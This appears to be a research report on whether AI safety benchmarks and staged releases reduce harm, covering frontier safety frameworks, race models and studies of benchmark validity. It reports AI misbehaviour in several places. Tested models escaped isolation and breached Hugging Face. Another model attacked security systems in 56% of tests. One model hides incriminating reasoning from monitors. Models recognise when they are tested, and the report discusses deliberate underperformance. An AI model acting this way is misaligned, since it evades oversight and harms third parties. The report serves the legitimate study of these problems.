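# Whether systematic benchmarking and staged release improve safety at frontier AI developers

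## What is tested, how releases are staged, and what would count as safer

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Before releasing a new model, they usually test it for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into protected computers, and for bad behaviour, such as ignoring the limits its operators have set. Much of this testing uses benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that lets testers compare models. Some developers also practise staged release, in which they make a model available in steps, starting with few users or a weaker version, and use the time between steps to find and fix problems.

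The companies describe benchmarking and staged release as safety measures. It is hard to find out whether these practices reduce harm, because a harm that did not happen leaves no record. If a developer holds a model back for three months and no disaster follows, the delay may have prevented one, or there may have been none to prevent.

### From a test to a harm avoided

Testing reduces harm only through a chain of steps. Testers run the model through their tasks. The developer compares the result with a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which its published rules require stronger protections. Its managers then decide whether to release the model, restrict it, delay it or add safeguards, which are measures that limit misuse or misbehaviour, such as trained refusals, filters, monitoring and account bans. Finally, the decision has to change what a person or a model does.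 A system card, the document in which a developer reports its tests of a model at release, can cover everything up to the decision but not the decision's effect, which comes later.

Each of these steps has failed at least once. In the public history of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that some of its tests before October 2024 lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason in writing or keeping the best of several attempts. Tests without these techniques understate what a determined user could get from the model, though Anthropic judged the risk of a large understatement to be low.

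Judging whether a model has crossed a threshold can turn into guesswork. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Despite its decision, it published a report on the model's sabotage risks.

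A company can also change the rule that links a test result to a release decision. OpenAI had said it would release nothing above "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reported that in April 2025 OpenAI said it would consider releasing "high risk" models after taking steps to reduce the danger, and even "critical risk" ones if a rival had already released something similar.

Even a sound release decision can fail in practice. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service, planning to publish the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) later. The weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023).

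Testing can also cause harm, and any estimate of its safety benefit has to subtract that harm. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes internal cybersecurity tests in which the company's models, running with reduced safeguards, got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that nobody was monitoring the model that escaped, because OpenAI had underestimated what it could do.

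### Capability, behaviour and safeguards

Developers use the term "safety test" for three different measurements. A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, especially whether it could help cause serious harm. A behavioural test measures whether the model cheats, deceives or oversteps its instructions when nobody is trying to misuse it. In a safeguard test, testers try to defeat the model's protections, often with jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to give help its safeguards are meant to block.

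OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports tests of GPT-6 Astra's capability, behaviour and safeguards. To measure capability, testers used ExploitBench, a benchmark on which a model must turn known software flaws into working attacks, and Astra scored 100%. To test behaviour, they set very hard tasks with a tempting target nearby and checked whether the model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing the work. The older model GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without its production safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of these tests, while Astra never did. To test safeguards, they tried cyber jailbreaks, and Astra refused 91.5% of the requests while Sol refused 59%.

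A high score is alarming on a capability test and reassuring on a safeguard test. Each kind of test also has different weaknesses. A capability score is a lower bound, since users may later find better ways to draw the ability out, and it can mislead if the test questions have leaked into the training data. (OpenAI worried about this with ExploitBench and built a new set from 20 recently disclosed flaws.) In behavioural tests, a model may act differently because it recognises that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. Safeguard tests cover only the attacks that testers thought of. A refusal rate of 91.5% also doesn't give the chance that an attack fails, because attackers can try again, and filters and monitors behind the refusals may still catch them.

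A new model can also improve on some safety measures and get worse on others. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for the same model reports better resistance to jailbreaks and better respect for security limits, but also that Astra is less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, which human and automated monitors rely on. No formula combines these results into a single safety score. A model that beats its predecessor on every safeguard test can still increase the total danger if the help that gets past its safeguards is more powerful.

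"Safer" ought to mean that fewer or milder harms happen than would have happened otherwise, and a better score does not by itself show this. One measurement that comes closer is uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with a model than with other tools. Looser measures make it easier to present general gains in capability, or ordinary business conduct, as progress in safety, a practice called safetywashing.

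### The forms of staged release

Solaiman sorted the ways of releasing a system along a gradient of six levels, from least to most open. The levels are fully closed systems, which nobody outside the developer can use; staged release; hosted access, where people use the model through the developer's own website or app; API access, where outside programmers connect their software to a model that stays on a server; downloadable models; and fully open systems, which include training data and code. As access widens, outsiders can study the system better, but the developer loses control over its use. Solaiman also argues that closed systems concentrate power in a few rich organisations.

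Staged release fits a little awkwardly on this scale because it is a way of moving a system between the other five states. Developers have done this in several ways.

One way to stage a release is to publish smaller models first, as OpenAI did in 2019 when it released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months. Another is restricted access, which lets only vetted users use a model or its most dangerous abilities. GPT-6 Astra went first to a limited set of organisations, with paying customers to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A developer can also give everyone the model but hold back particular functions, as OpenAI did by keeping Astra's strongest cybersecurity abilities for a small group of testers.

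The last way to stage a release is to publish the model's weights only at the end, or never. Anyone can download, run and alter the parameters of an open-weight model, so nobody can recall it. *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, which Partnership on AI wrote with companies, academics and civil-society groups, warns that after such a release the original developers effectively cannot shut down the systems that others build. It also lists rules for staged rollout, and for when not to release at all, among the minimum practices for a developer.

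Staged release can begin before any customer sees the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides the company's protections among research, internal deployment, and external deployment. OpenAI contains models in isolated environments during research, then tests their alignment and monitors them closely during internal deployment.

When GPT-2 came out in 2019, "staged release" meant publishing the weights of a weaker version before those of the full one. Most leading models now run only on servers that their developers control, and the term is used loosely for starting with limited access, with no agreed definition. Each step of the GPT-2 release was permanent, but a company that hosts its model can later withdraw access, so lessons from one kind of release can't be assumed to apply to the other.

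The time between stages also matters. Solaiman estimated that substantial research on a system's social effects takes weeks, months and sometimes years. A gap of a few days between release to vetted users and release to paying customers may expose a crude jailbreak, but it is too short for such research. Staging helps most when a new model is much better than those already available and the developer's tests and safeguards are weak. If the model is only slightly better, there are few new problems to find.

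### How a safety framework is built

A safety framework is a developer's published rules on which test results require which protections, or a halt. Anthropic issued its first in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December. These frameworks began as self-imposed commitments, and Anthropic (2026) still called its own policy a "voluntary framework" in February 2026. Laws have begun to cover some of the same ground. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a companion document on how its practices compare with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice.

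Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, OpenAI tracks an ability if it offers a plausible path to severe harm, if testers can measure it, and if the harm would be both new compared with what existing tools allow and either immediate or impossible to undo. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Three categories meet these criteria, and each has two thresholds. OpenAI briefly defines High capability as one that could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm" and Critical capability as one that could open "unprecedented new pathways".

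| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice with basic training meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering cycle of a biological threat without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
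| AI self-improvement | Equals giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
| Required response | Security controls; for biology and cybersecurity, also safeguards against misuse before outside release | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard |

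OpenAI first runs automated tests, each with a warning score set in advance, but no score stops a release by itself. If the results are unclear, experts may investigate further with laboratory studies or by trying to get dangerous help from the model. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, then reviews all the evidence and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject it, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

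The wording also leaves OpenAI discretion, because it can release a High model once the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and the framework gives no figure for "sufficiently". A critique titled *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* concludes that, without a stated level of assurance, the document "isn't much of a commitment". That seems right about the safeguards, but the thresholds are concrete enough that an outsider could argue from evidence that a model has crossed one.

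The critique also noted that OpenAI had not worked out its response to Critical capabilities. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. Eleven days later, it was still promising to "evolve" the framework in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. By September 1, it had placed Astra at Critical and judged the new safeguards good enough for release.

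Established risk management instead starts with an organisation deciding how much risk it will accept. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) place that decision in the first of five stages (planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation). They find that emerging safety practices at frontier developers often depart from such procedures. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and held some larger runs for longer while it settled its standard, but it already had the model that the standard would be used to judge.

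### Three claims, and what would support them

Defenders of testing and staged release say these practices reduce harm. Sceptics say they mainly help companies win customers, publicity or gentler regulation. A more modest claim is that measurement lets outsiders check a company's statements about safety instead of taking its word for them.

The sceptics' claim does not refute the defenders', though people often argue as if it did. A company that delays a model because it lacks the computers to serve it still keeps a dangerous ability out of attackers' hands during the delay. A sincere company can run tests that miss the danger, and outsiders might precisely confirm a refusal rate that has no bearing on real attacks. Motive matters mostly for predicting how long caution will last, since a company that is cautious because caution is profitable will stay cautious only while that remains true.

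Judging whether these practices reduce harm requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without the test or the delay. Suppose a developer limits a model that is good at finding software flaws to defenders for six months, but a rival releases an equally capable model to everyone after two months. The defenders' head start, the time they have with a capability before attackers get something comparable, is two months. The other four months of restricted access add little protection and still have drawbacks. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) noted that OpenAI acknowledged its limits on Astra would also block some legitimate work on fixing vulnerabilities.

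The choice of baseline can determine in advance whether a model counts as safe, and OpenAI's framework uses two. Its High threshold for biology compares a model with the tools of 2021, so one that helps novices make weapons remains dangerous by that standard however many strong models other companies publish. Its clause on rivals compares a model with whatever is already on the market, so each release makes the next one look more harmless. Under that clause, if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own, provided that it says so publicly, that overall risk does not meaningfully rise and that it stays more protective than the rival.

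Researchers can estimate the counterfactual only indirectly. They can run experiments that give some volunteers a model and others only ordinary tools, though the results may not apply to terrorists. They can follow a staged release over time, or compare misuse across developers with different practices, though those developers also differ in their users and in how hard they look for misuse. A flaw that testers found and engineers fixed before release is more direct evidence, but only if someone would otherwise have exploited it.

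Evidence about motives has to come from cases where safety and profit conflict. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the model use it covers. But this expense followed an embarrassing breach, and a company that cared only about its reputation might have paid it too. A costly delay that followed no scandal and had no expected commercial benefit would be stronger evidence of concern for safety.

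Checkability is the easiest of the three to examine. An outsider can ask whether a company's statement is specific enough to be wrong, whether independent testers had enough access to repeat the measurement, and whether the company's earlier statements held up. In its framework, OpenAI promises to publish test results and its reasons for a release, redacting what it thinks necessary. For models it decides need deeper testing, it also promises independent evaluation "when available and feasible".

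## Theoretical arguments for and against

Defenders and sceptics of testing and staged release often reason from simple mathematical models. Most of the numbers in these models are invented, so the models can show which assumptions matter but not how large the risk is.

### What a passed test is worth

Let p be the chance, before any testing, that a new AI model is dangerous enough to need stronger protections. The detection rate s is the chance that a test catches a dangerous model, and the false-alarm rate f is the chance that it flags a harmless one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the risk that remains after a model passes:

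p(1 − s) / (p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f))

Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous (p = 10%) and that a test wrongly flags 10% of the harmless ones (f = 10%). If the test detects 70% of the dangerous models, the other 30 pass along with 810 harmless ones, so the risk that a model is dangerous after passing is 30 in 840, or about 3.6%. If the test detects only 30%, 70 dangerous models pass and the risk is about 8%, only slightly below the 10% before testing.

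The risk before testing matters just as much. If half of all new models were dangerous, a model that passed the better test would still have a 25% chance of being dangerous. A test can therefore become much less reassuring as models grow stronger, even if its detection rate stays the same.

A safety test protects the public only if it changes the developer's decisions. For example, a developer might test a group of models that includes 100 dangerous ones, and find that 70 of those fail, along with 90 harmless models. If the developer releases every model anyway, all 100 dangerous ones reach the public, as they would have without the test. If it holds back every model that fails, it stops 70 dangerous models but also delays 90 harmless ones.

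A test can even do harm if developers treat a pass as a reason to drop other precautions. Suppose a developer without a test would put safeguards on all 1,000 models, preventing half the harm from the dangerous ones. The remaining harm equals that of 50 unprotected dangerous models. If the developer instead tests the models, holds back those that fail and removes the safeguards from those that pass, 70 unprotected dangerous models are released with the 30% test, which is worse than not testing, and 30 with the 70% test.

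The safety benefit of benchmarking depends heavily on how often tests detect dangerous capabilities, and nobody knows that rate for the worst dangers. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that testers have no principled way to tell whether they have drawn out everything a model can do. They cite GPT-4 Turbo, which exploited 5% of one set of software flaws in its first evaluation and 71% on a single attempt after other researchers gave it better tools.

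Barnett and Thiergart accept that testing for misuse could work in principle, provided that testers are better than attackers at finding dangerous uses. Testers can have advantages, such as access to versions of the model without safety training, but they lose these if someone steals the weights. A model with harmful aims of its own is harder to test because it might deliberately do badly, in which case tests would be least likely to detect danger in the models where detection matters most.

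Critics doubt that tests give early warning of dangerous abilities. Developers hope to notice a milder ability before the dangerous one appears, but the two could appear together, or both between one round of tests and the next.

These are good reasons not to rely on a pass, but a failure is more informative. In the invented example, failing the 70% test raises the estimated risk from 10% to 44%, and failing the 30% test raises it to 25%. The case for testing is strongest where developers act on failures and don't become less careful after passes.

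### What a head start is worth

Suppose defenders have a T-month head start with a model that is good at finding software flaws. If they fix a share r of the remaining known flaws each month, a share (1 − r)^T of the flaws known at the start is still open when the head start ends.

In a hypothetical case where defenders have a five-month head start, fixing 10% of the remaining flaws each month leaves about 59% open, while fixing 30% a month leaves about 17%. At the slower rate, defenders would need about 17 months to get down to 17%. Funding faster repairs may therefore protect people more than extending the delay. Each extra month also closes fewer flaws. At the faster rate, defenders close 30 of every 100 original flaws in the first month but only about 7 in the fifth.

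This calculation leaves out several things:

- **Newly found flaws.** If defenders start with 100 known flaws and find 20 more each month, the list grows to about 141 after five months at the slower rate and shrinks to about 72 at the faster one. A longer list isn't necessarily bad news, because the flaws existed before anyone found them, but it is a valuable thing to steal.
- **Uninstalled patches.** If users install only 60% of the fixes, half the flaws remain usable at the faster rate instead of 17%. Publishing a patch also shows attackers where to look.
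- **Leaks.** If attackers have a 5% chance each month of getting into the restricted model, the chance that they do so within five months is about 23%.

The argument for staged release also assumes that defenders can use the delay to fix the weaknesses a model might help attackers exploit. Software makers can patch a program in days, but there is no equally quick fix for people's vulnerability to a pathogen. For a model that helps people make biological weapons, restricting access for a few months mostly postpones the danger, unless governments and companies use the time to develop vaccines or to screen orders for synthetic DNA.

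When the danger is a loss of control over AI, delay likewise helps only to the extent that people learn or repair something during it. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan (2026) modelled companies that slow down their research while safety science advances. With the values Gan chose, each month of safety research makes every later stage about 8% less dangerous. If people learned nothing from this research, slowing down would only prolong their exposure to dangerous systems.

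### Races, and what rivals know about each other

How long a developer's head start lasts depends on its rivals, who may change their plans in response to what it publishes or withholds. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early mathematical model of a race among n teams to build the first transformative AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability between 0 and µ and chooses a level of caution between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus caution wins, and its level of caution is the probability that its AI works safely rather than causing a disaster.

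A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster.

When teams know nobody's capability, including their own, a team that cuts its caution by a tiny amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by µ, which reflects how much skill matters in the race. Winning instead of losing is worth the team's caution times e, the level of enmity between teams. But with n teams, the cut also makes a disaster more likely in the 1-in-n case where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when caution equals µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. More teams or more enmity therefore mean less caution. Teams are more careful when µ is large, because skill then decides the race and reducing caution gains little.

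When every team knows every capability, only the gap between the top two matters. The leader's caution equals its lead divided by e, so a close race is a dangerous one. Putting invented values into the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues gives these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity e | Range of capability µ | Teams know nothing | Each team knows its own capability | Every team knows every capability |
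|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

The last two columns matter for benchmarking, because published scores tell companies how far ahead or behind they are. That knowledge lowers the chance of disaster from 56% to 42% with moderate enmity and µ at 1, but raises it from 8% to 23% with full enmity and µ at 4. In this model, disaster is always least likely when companies know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals', but companies that test their own systems already know their own.

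These results rest on strong assumptions. The race happens once, the highest score always wins, and only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relaxed the second assumption by adding luck to a race between two states. If k₁ and k₂ are their capabilities minus their caution, the first state wins with this probability:

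exp(m·k₁) / (exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂))

Emery-Xu and colleagues model a race between states in which the number m measures how decisive a small lead is. At m = 0 the winner is random, and as m grows the stronger state wins almost every time. They found that public knowledge of capabilities is less risky than private knowledge unless m is high. Rivals compete less when they discover that the gap between them is wide but cut corners when they discover that it is narrow, and the second effect dominates only when a tiny lead is highly decisive.

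In both of these models the competitors choose their caution once and can't respond to each other afterwards, as real companies can. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two firms adjust their speed continuously while safety research advances at a fixed rate, slower than the firms' top speed. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, a disaster that ends both firms' profits becomes possible. Both firms race when the danger is low, and self-interest alone keeps them at the pace of safety research when it is high. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome can sustain itself, and each firm's restraint depends on its belief that the other would respond if it cheated.

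Such restraint depends on each firm seeing what the other is doing. Suppose a firm's progress stays hidden for L months, until it deploys its AI. If safety research moves at a fraction g of the firms' top speed, a firm that secretly speeds up gains a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival can react. With a hypothetical lag of six months and g equal to one half, the lead equals three months of full-speed work. At intermediate levels of danger, mutual restraint survives only if the lag is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside companies could shorten the lag by reporting on unreleased systems.

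Theorists disagree about openness largely because they make different assumptions about whether companies can react to what they learn about rivals. Knowing a rival's position only helps a company decide how much to skimp on safety if it can't react, but lets it catch cheating and match restraint if it can. On this view, the worst form of staged release is a long stage that nobody outside the company knows about. Announcing the restricted model along with its test results would avoid much of that problem.

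Better monitoring doesn't always help. An earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), models firms that can stop permanently but aren't sure their rival ever would. If firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, they can keep racing forever. If they learn somewhat faster, each can also be tempted to wait for the other to stop first. At moderate levels of trust, improving transparency can therefore eliminate restraint at first and restore it only as transparency improves further.

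### When safer technology invites more risk

Rivals may also take more risk because a technology has become safer, as when a driver goes faster because of a seat belt. This is called risk compensation. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) applied the idea to two states racing to use a dangerous technology. Each can wait, deploy a weaker version that it understands well, or deploy the strongest version it can build, which improves its chance of winning but carries a greater risk of disaster for both states.

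In one numerical example, two states have fairly low enmity and one is ahead. Each deployment of the strongest version of the technology carries a risk of disaster. If that risk is above about 20%, both states hold off deploying it while the gap between them lasts. Between about 17% and 20%, only the state that is behind holds off. Below about 17%, both always deploy the strongest version they have. A safety improvement that brings the risk just below either threshold can therefore raise the overall chance of disaster, because the additional deployments outweigh the lower risk of each one. Larger improvements eventually lower the overall chance again.

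This result requires that both states were holding back out of fear of a disaster and that the improvement applies to the version they were afraid to use. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes related work by Trager and four co-authors, in which companies trade safety against performance. If companies already push performance as far as they can, they cannot become more reckless, so any safety gain reduces risk. If they have been holding back, competition can cancel the whole gain. Modeling Cooperation considers an increase in total risk highly unlikely in practice because it requires restrictive assumptions.

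Faster development seems more likely to cancel part of a safety gain than all of it. Gan estimated this effect for three companies in a race with a 75% chance of catastrophe, a figure taken from a scenario and not from data. If safety research became 25% more productive and the companies kept their speed, the chance would fall to 63%. But the companies would respond by raising the share of their computing power that goes to research from 50% to 61%, so the chance would fall only to 66%. Across this and the larger improvements Gan tried, the faster race cancelled 26% to 34% of the gain.

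Gan also estimated how much one cautious company can reduce risk alone. When one of the three companies in the model nearly stops its research, its rivals slow down only a little, and risk falls by 27% as much as it would under a rule binding all three. The model covers the speed of research, not the timing of releases, and its companies care only about their profits and survival. Still, the result suggests that one company's restraint is useful but far from enough.

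Companies that are behind may also be the least likely to show restraint. Stafford and colleagues found that a capable competitor with a hostile rival takes fewer risks once it catches up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some experimental support. People chose between safe and unsafe development in a simulated race, and those who fell behind chose the unsafe option more often, though the players had far less to lose than a company does.

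### Releasing in order to learn

OpenAI has long defended a policy it calls iterative deployment. The company argues that releasing a series of gradually stronger systems exposes problems that laboratory tests miss and lets society adapt in small steps instead of one large jump.

The statistical part of this argument is sound. If a failure occurs with probability q in each conversation, the chance of seeing it at least once in N conversations is 1 − (1 − q)^N. Suppose, for illustration, that a failure happens once in 100,000 conversations. Testers who run 1,000 ordinary conversations have a 1% chance of seeing it. A restricted release with 50,000 conversations has about a 39% chance of revealing it, and a million public conversations will almost certainly do so. Testers do better than this suggests because they deliberately search for failures, but they can search only where they think to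 look.

Learning from harm after release makes sense only if the harm is survivable, someone notices it, and the developer can act on it. A hosted chatbot that gives bad medical advice may meet all three conditions, since the company can correct or withdraw it. An open-weight model that helps someone start an epidemic does not, because the harm is too great and the developer cannot withdraw the model. The argument therefore supports releasing ordinary products early, but it gives much weaker support for releasing a model whose first serious failure could be a catastrophe.

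Critics reply that each release also speeds up the race. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), companies feel pressure to answer a rival's breakthrough with their own releases, often cutting short planned safety tests to do so. The small steps meant to give society time to adapt might then come closer together. The strength of this objection depends on what rivals would have done otherwise. If they already know about a new model from its benchmark scores, keeping it from the public may not slow them down much. Prompt release also shortens the time a model stays hidden from rivals, which makes mutual restraint less difficult.

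A restricted stage is a compromise between these positions. It gives developers some evidence from real use while limiting any damage. But it may miss rare failures, and vetted users probably don't behave like the people most likely to misuse a model.

### When the test becomes the target

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A benchmark score may track safety fairly closely as long as nobody tries to raise it. Once a release, a bonus or a regulator's approval depends on the score, developers have a reason to raise it in whatever way is easiest, which may not make the model safer.

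Benchmark scores can overstate a model's safety even when the developer acts in good faith. Suppose that half the variation in scores among versions of a model reflects real differences in safety and the other half is luck. A developer who picks a version scoring 10 points above average should expect it to be only about 5 points better than average. The more versions the developer tries, the more luck is likely to have raised the highest score.

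Repeated testing does more damage. A developer using the test with a 70% detection rate might adjust a model that fails and test it again, for up to five attempts in total. If the adjustments don't change the danger and each result is independent, a dangerous model eventually passes with a probability of 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. Nearly all harmless models pass too. The chance that a model that passes is dangerous is then about 8.5%, compared with 3.6% when every model gets one attempt. Testing is meant to lead to fixes, but this problem arises when a fix removes the symptom that the test detects and leaves its cause.

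Whether a developer benefits from a high or low score depends on the test. On a safeguard test, a developer wants a high score and may train against the known attacks. On a test for dangerous abilities, a developer that wants to avoid expensive protections benefits from a low score, which it can get by making little effort to elicit the ability. Outsiders would struggle to detect this, for the same reason Barnett and Thiergart give for doubting passes in general.

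To limit the gaming that Goodhart's law predicts, developers can keep test questions secret, replace them often, or have someone with no stake in the result run the test. But secrecy makes it harder for others to repeat a measurement, so a secret benchmark may be less useful for checking a company's claims.

### What the evidence has to supply

Each of these arguments depends on quantities that theory can't provide:

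- how often tests catch dangerous models and raise false alarms, and how many models are dangerous to begin with;
- how often a failed test changes a decision, and how often a pass leads a developer to drop other protections;
- how long a head start lasts before rivals or open-weight models catch up, how fast defenders fix flaws and users install the fixes, and how often restricted access leaks;
- how much rivals change their speed or caution in response to a release, a delay or a published score;
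- how many serious problems public use reveals that testers missed, and how much harm people suffer before the developer fixes them;
- how closely scores still follow real harm after developers have started trying to improve them.

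## Whether safety tests measure safety

Measuring how often safety tests catch dangerous models would require models already known to be dangerous, so researchers have studied the tests instead. They have found that many safety scores mostly reflect a model's general ability, and that the newest models often recognise when they are being tested.

### Scores that rise with general ability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether models score higher on safety benchmarks simply because they are more capable. If so, a developer could safetywash, or present a capability gain as a safety gain, just by training a bigger model and reporting its score.

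The researchers started with 26 chat models, ranging from one with half a billion parameters to some of the strongest open-weight models of the time. They collected the models' scores on 12 capability benchmarks, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and converted them to a common scale. Then they used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores along which the models differed most. This combination accounted for 71% of the variation, so they used it as a general capability score.

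Next they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the same order, 0% means no relation, and −100% means the reverse order. They arranged every scale so that a higher score meant a safer model. These are some of their results:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
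| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, for research on supervising stronger models | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting jailbreaks that people wrote | −31.4% |
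| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding ethical violations in text adventure games | −53.0% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

TruthfulQA scores track general ability about as closely as mathematics scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, track each other (a correlation of 81.5%). Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of safety benchmarks overlap heavily with capability, but that share depends on what counts as a safety benchmark. Their list includes GPQA, a set of graduate science questions, and Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the answer they prefer, and neither looks much like a safety test.

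The choice of formula alone can turn a safety measure into a capability measure. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Researchers often score this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, for which lower is better. It splits into two parts:

Brier score = average of (p − c)² + average of p(1 − p)

Here c is the model's confidence and p is the share of answers at that confidence that are right. Only the first part measures calibration. A model that always claims 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.24. A model that always claims 99% and is right 95% of the time is overconfident, yet it scores about 0.05, which looks much better, because it gets more answers right. Across the chat models, performance on the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy,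 compared with 20.1% for a measure built from the first part alone.

When the correlation is high, a better score is weak evidence of safety work, since a larger model would probably have achieved it anyway. The improvement can still be real, because stronger models may well repeat fewer misconceptions, and users benefit whatever the cause. A low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is any good, because random scores would also have a correlation near zero. WMDP's correlation is strongly negative because dangerous knowledge grows along with other knowledge. A developer can't improve that score by making a model more capable, so it is harder to misuse in publicity.

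Correlations are also usually higher across models that range from tiny to large than across close rivals, so general ability may explain less of the difference between two leading models in 2026. Still, developers have used such scores in the way Ren and colleagues feared. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes some questions whose text gives away the answer, and its creators meant these only as a control. Scores on these questions have a 76.8% correlation with capability, and Google DeepMind reported those scores as a safety result.

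### Whether a test measures what it names

Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) stress that a score's validity depends on how it is used. A jailbreak test may measure resistance to jailbreaks well but be a poor guide for a company choosing which model to trust with its email. They also cite a 2025 review by Bean and co-authors that examined construct-validity problems across 445 language-model benchmarks.

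Wang and colleagues tested whether four safety benchmarks for AI agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks) were interchangeable. They used up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. Three of the benchmarks covered the same 18 models and ranked them differently. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, ranked safest on AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks. On R-Judge, which tests how well a model judges records of agents' actions, it labelled only 4% of the harmless records as harmless, the worst result of the 18.

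This may be partly because AgentHarm's score counts how much of a harmful task the model completes and gives no separate credit for refusing, so a model too weak to finish the task looks as safe as one that declines it.

R-Judge has a different flaw. Its main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that a model flags with the share of its warnings that are correct. About 53% of the records are unsafe, so a program that always answers "unsafe" flags all of them, is correct in 53% of its warnings and gets an F1 of 0.69. That is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models with usable results, even though all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree.

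General ability again explained some scores but not others. Models that did better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, also did better on R-Judge when Wang and colleagues gave equal weight to safe and unsafe records (a correlation of 71%), but they were hardly better at recognising the safe records (16%). In fictional scenarios that tempted models to blackmail someone or leak secrets, models with higher MMLU scores tended to behave worse (−44%).

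These results are exploratory and come from one run of each model on each benchmark. Wang and colleagues show that a small sample can easily mislead. With seven models, they saw an apparent trade-off between two of the safety scores, a correlation of −64%, but it disappeared with 18 models. After allowing for general knowledge, the closest agreement they found was 72%, between AgentHarm and a jailbreak test. Both measure whether a model goes along with harmful requests, so safety tests can agree when they measure nearly the same thing.

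*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) compared 210 safety benchmarks with the methods engineers use to manage risk. It found that 170 tested only for dangers researchers already understood, using triggers chosen in advance. Another 33 searched for new versions of familiar problems, and just two could reveal dangers nobody had foreseen. Only 72 of the 210 came with documentation of what they could miss.

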